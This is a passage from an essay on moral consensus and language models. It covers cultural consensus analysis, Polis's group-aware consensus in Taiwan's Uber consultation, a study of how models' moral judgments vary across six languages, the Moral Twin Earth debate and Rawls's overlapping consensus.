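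The method works well when its assumptions hold. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Estimates of the students' competence based only on their agreement with one another had a correlation of 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers, and the reconstructed answer key was right on 39 questions. It was wrong on the other because most students mistakenly thought the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton.

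Researchers check the first assumption by looking at the table of agreement between every pair of people. If there is one answer key, a single factor should account for most of the table. A factor assigns each person a number, such as a competence, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table it explains. Romney and colleagues required everyone's number on the first factor to be positive, the first eigenvalue to be several times the second, and the remaining eigenvalues to be small and decline slowly. In the students' test, the first three eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71 and 2.28.

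They then applied the test to the beliefs of city dwellers in Guatemala about 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the values on the first factor were negative. A negative value would mean that a person systematically knew the wrong answers, which makes no sense if everyone shares the same answer key. To check whether there were two separate cultures, the researchers analyzed only the 12 people with positive values, but that group failed the test too. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

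We can estimate how the two moral camps would do on this test, assuming many authors. Following a camp's template 90% of the time corresponds to a competence of 0.8, because someone who knows the template's answer to 80% of the questions and guesses on the other 20% gets half of those guesses right.

| Population | First eigenvalue divided by second | Estimated competence, larger camp | Estimated competence, smaller camp |
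|---|---|---|---|
| One template for everyone | very large | 0.80 | no second camp |
| Camps of 80% and 20% | 5.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Two equal camps | 2.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The equal camps have a low ratio, which would warn a researcher against accepting a single answer key. The 80/20 population has a slightly higher ratio than the students' general knowledge test (5.15), and all its values are positive. A researcher who relied only on these two signs would accept a single answer key containing the larger camp's verdict on all 300 contested questions. Authors in the smaller camp would appear half as competent as the others, although they follow their own template just as faithfully.

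The remaining eigenvalues would reveal the split. In the 80/20 population, the second would be far larger than the third, whereas the students' remaining eigenvalues declined slowly. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose a way to judge whether a group shares one culture without relying on the ratio of the first two eigenvalues.

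Romney and colleagues intended their model for shared knowledge and wrote that preferences would need a different one. Whether moral verdicts are more like knowledge or preferences is disputed. Researchers could still run the test on a language model by having it predict the verdicts of a thousand authors and analyzing the agreement between those authors. If a single factor dominated even on contested questions, the language model would be treating disagreement as error.

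### One table of votes, two summaries

Polis is an online tool that governments and civic groups use to find out what large numbers of people think about an issue. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's by choosing agree, disagree or pass (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It uses the table to produce a map of how participants differ and a list of statements that every group supports.

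To make the map, the software fills in missing votes with the average for that statement, then finds the first two principal components. It groups nearby participants into two to five clusters. Since principal components leave out whatever everyone shares, a statement with unanimous support has no effect on the map.

The list comes from the votes within each cluster. For each cluster g and statement c, Polis estimates the probability of agreement as

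P(g, c) = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote),

and multiplies these probabilities across the clusters. Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus. Suppose one cluster has 900 participants and the other 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agreement in the large cluster | Agreement in the small cluster | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
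| First statement | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| Second statement | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

The first statement is more popular, but Polis ranks the second one higher because both clusters support it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a similar measure, the lowest level of agreement in any group, which would be 20% for the first statement and 75% for the second. Both measures are graded versions of the intersection, with groups in place of individuals, so they depend on how people are grouped. *Democratic Policy Development* grouped people by demographic characteristics such as religion and political party, while Polis groups them by their votes.

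In 2015, organizers in Taiwan used Polis for a public consultation on whether and how Uber should operate there. After they removed unsuitable statements and participants who had cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants formed two clusters, one for Uber and one against. The first principal component, which separated the clusters, accounted for 22% of the variance, and the second for 6.2%. Yet both clusters thought that drivers should carry liability insurance, that regulation should be fair, and that safety mattered a great deal. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve taxi services.

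Whether a statement divided people could depend on its wording. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could be better. Both groups wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. People often agree more easily on general statements. Nearly every society approves of respecting property, for example, but societies disagree about what people can own. A search for common ground can therefore produce a long list of shared views without settling the original dispute.

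A network that learned to predict every participant's votes would have the information needed to produce both the map and the list. But its training would not reward multiplying the clusters' levels of agreement, since that calculation doesn't help predict anyone's vote.

Critics dispute whether the list is a consensus. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" by replacing agreement that people reach through discussion with a pattern in their votes. The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his group stopped using Polis after one trial. The software had identified consensus among statements with no substantive connection, and he thought only in-person discussion could produce a real consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise describes voting on Polis as a "minimally reflective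 process".

These objections are persuasive if consensus means what people would accept after reflection, but less so if it means the opinions they already share, which is what Polis estimates. In Taiwan, the organizers followed the online vote with face-to-face discussions before the government made any law. A language model's training has no such stage, apart from whatever discussions people happened to write down.

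### Whose core it would be

The authors in a training corpus aren't a representative sample of humanity. English-language text makes up most of the training data for many models, so even if a model learns the majority view in its corpus perfectly, that may be the view of people who write a lot in English.

In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, revised 2026), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested how models' moral judgments change with language. They asked 13 openly available models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, to reason step by step about moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated some of the dilemmas from English or Chinese datasets and took others from UniMoral, which includes judgments from people in each language community. The researchers compared the models' answers with each community's majority judgment using weighted F1, an accuracy measure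 with a maximum of 1.

| Language | F1 on judgments collected in that language |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Poor translation can't explain these differences, because UniMoral exists in all six languages. The models also had no advantage in Chinese on dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged. They scored highest on those in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

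The Hindi F1 score of 0.32 is too low to be explained only by models applying English speakers' morality to Hindi speakers. If a question has two equally common answers, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5, and always giving the same answer gives about 0.33. The Hindi score therefore suggests that some models were failing at the task, perhaps by repeating one answer or misunderstanding the dilemma. The explanations in Hindi were also shorter. The low score may also partly reflect dilemmas on which the community itself disagreed, because a majority label hides how divided the annotators were.

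The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, identify the ethical theories in explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the 13 models. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences for people's wellbeing, was the most common type in every language except Hindi, making up 38–56% of the total. In Hindi, the most common type was deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. The explanations also went through similar stages in all six languages, such as identifying the problem and then applying an ethical principle. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with Llama's labels.

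If this pattern came from the shared core, the core would take sides in a way that comparing verdicts could miss. People have long disagreed about whether consequences matter more than duties, so a model that usually starts from consequences favors one side even when its verdicts differ between languages. However, the result comes from one model's explanations, and a model's stated reasons may not have produced its answer.

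Later training could also account for much of the pattern. Developers train assistants to explain themselves in an orderly way, often with examples written mainly in English, and models may pick up the habit of weighing costs and benefits from those examples. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for phrases that matched the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were in passages that matched the training text exactly, so the model was not simply copying. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages supplied a much larger share of the matching documents for Russian answers than for English ones.

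Farid and colleagues acknowledge that these matches show where similar wording occurs, not what caused a judgment. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same models in all six languages would be more informative. If the base models continued moral arguments in each language with the reasoning typical of its speakers, and only the post-trained versions favored utilitarian reasoning in every language, the common pattern would come from post-training.

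### A shared concept without shared verdicts

Philosophers have long debated whether people can share a moral concept if they disagree about what falls under it. In 1991, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced a thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours whose inhabitants use the words "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They argue about how to treat one another, feel bound by their conclusions, and usually act on them. But the moral theory that best fits their use of these words differs from the one that best fits ours.

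Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, present a similar case. Suppose that if they reflected as well as possible, all humans would agree on a moral theory based on consequences, and all Martians would agree on one based on duties. If "right" means whatever satisfies the speaker's ideal theory, a human and a Martian who argue about whether an act is right are talking about two different properties, so both could be correct and they wouldn't really disagree. Horgan and Timmons find this implausible because humans and Martians who met would translate each other's moral words, argue about what to do, and think they really disagreed.

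Their targets are philosophers who identify rightness with a natural property, one that science could in principle investigate. The example also helps clarify what a shared core could be. A network trained on text from both planets could store just once that calling an act wrong criticizes it, gives a reason against doing it, and invites a defense. It would need to store separately which acts people on each planet call wrong. The network would then have a shared moral concept that doesn't settle the disputes between the planets.

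The shared rules for using moral words may not settle many verdicts. Horgan and Timmons consider this question when discussing theories that define moral terms by common platitudes, such as Jackson's moral functionalism. Some platitudes are formal, such as the principle that if an act is wrong for one person, it is wrong for anyone similar in similar circumstances. Others have more content, such as the claim that right acts show equal concern and respect. Horgan and Timmons argue that both kinds together are compatible with far too many moral theories. For example, a supporter and an opponent of high taxes can each claim to show equal concern and respect.

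They also doubt that humans would converge. Their example is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of his dispute with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, over whether the government may fund welfare and public schools. Both men were thoughtful and well informed, and neither seemed likely to change his mind after further reflection. This is a single case, and nobody can show that either man had reflected as well as possible, but it would be rash to assume that a model's shared core contains an answer they would have agreed on.

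*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment leaves out too much detail and is no longer convincing once someone fills it in. Other critics accept that the two populations don't really disagree, but *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* rejects this response.

Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* (2024) that people can disagree even if they mean different things by their words. In their example, Sonya calls giving to charity "obligatory" and Kano, who comes from another world, denies it. Both statements may be true, because "obligatory" may mean something different in each world. But Sonya also believes that people usually have especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and Kano doesn't. Their beliefs about how people have reason to act are therefore incompatible, whatever their moral words refer to.

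If Elliott and Isserow are right, the appearance of real disagreement doesn't show that both sides share a moral concept. A network could store two concepts, one for each world, that play similar roles in people's decisions. The worlds would have to share a more general idea of having a reason to do something. That idea applies to choosing a restaurant as well as to giving to charity, so this reply leaves more room for the view that the core is general evaluation.

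Settling the dispute about meaning would also leave a practical question open, and that question may matter more. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both communities' norms but still has to decide which to consult when choosing what to do. Knowing more about the meanings of moral words doesn't help the visitor decide. Someone using a language model that predicts every moral outlook perfectly would be in a similar position.

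### Shared verdicts without a shared theory

Conversely, people can agree on verdicts while disagreeing about what justifies them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a free society could remain stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and philosophical beliefs. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same basic principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Christian might defend religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, a follower of Kant because people should govern themselves, and a follower of Mill because freedom helps people flourish.

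This seems to fit the 700 agreed questions closely, since a network could store the shared verdict on religious freedom once and each tradition's justification separately. But people who agree on a verdict for different reasons may disagree about new cases. Two authors might both condemn killing patients, one because life is sacred and the other because it deprives people of a future they want. If a dying patient asks for a lethal injection, the first reason still applies and the second may not. A core that contained only their shared verdict would not predict either author's response.

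Rawls would also have objected to finding principles of justice by comparing existing outlooks and keeping whatever they have in common. He thought this would make a theory of justice "political in the wrong way", because the result would depend on which beliefs happened to be popular or powerful. He proposed working out principles from ideas of fairness and citizenship in a democratic culture, and only then asking whether people with different reasonable beliefs could support them. He also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which people keep only while it suits their interests. A network can record that two groups accept the same rule, but this alone doesn't show whether they do so on principle or because neither is strong enough to change it.

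In a 1995 exchange with Rawls, Jürgen Habermas asked whether an overlapping consensus helps to show that principles of justice are correct, or only that people will accept them and society will be stable. Rawls replied that the principles first need a justification of their own, and that citizens then find further support for them within their wider beliefs. He distinguished this from the kind of consensus that politicians assemble from existing interests. His reply answers Habermas only if the first justification succeeds, and counting how many outlooks accept the principles can't provide that justification.

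Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice as well as about religion and the good life. Citizens who all support freedom and equality still argue about taxation, abortion and free speech. Rawls had allowed for some of this disagreement by expecting agreement on a family of liberal conceptions of justice instead of a single one. But the wider the family, the less its members' agreement settles, and a shared core built from that agreement would leave the dispute about taxation unresolved.
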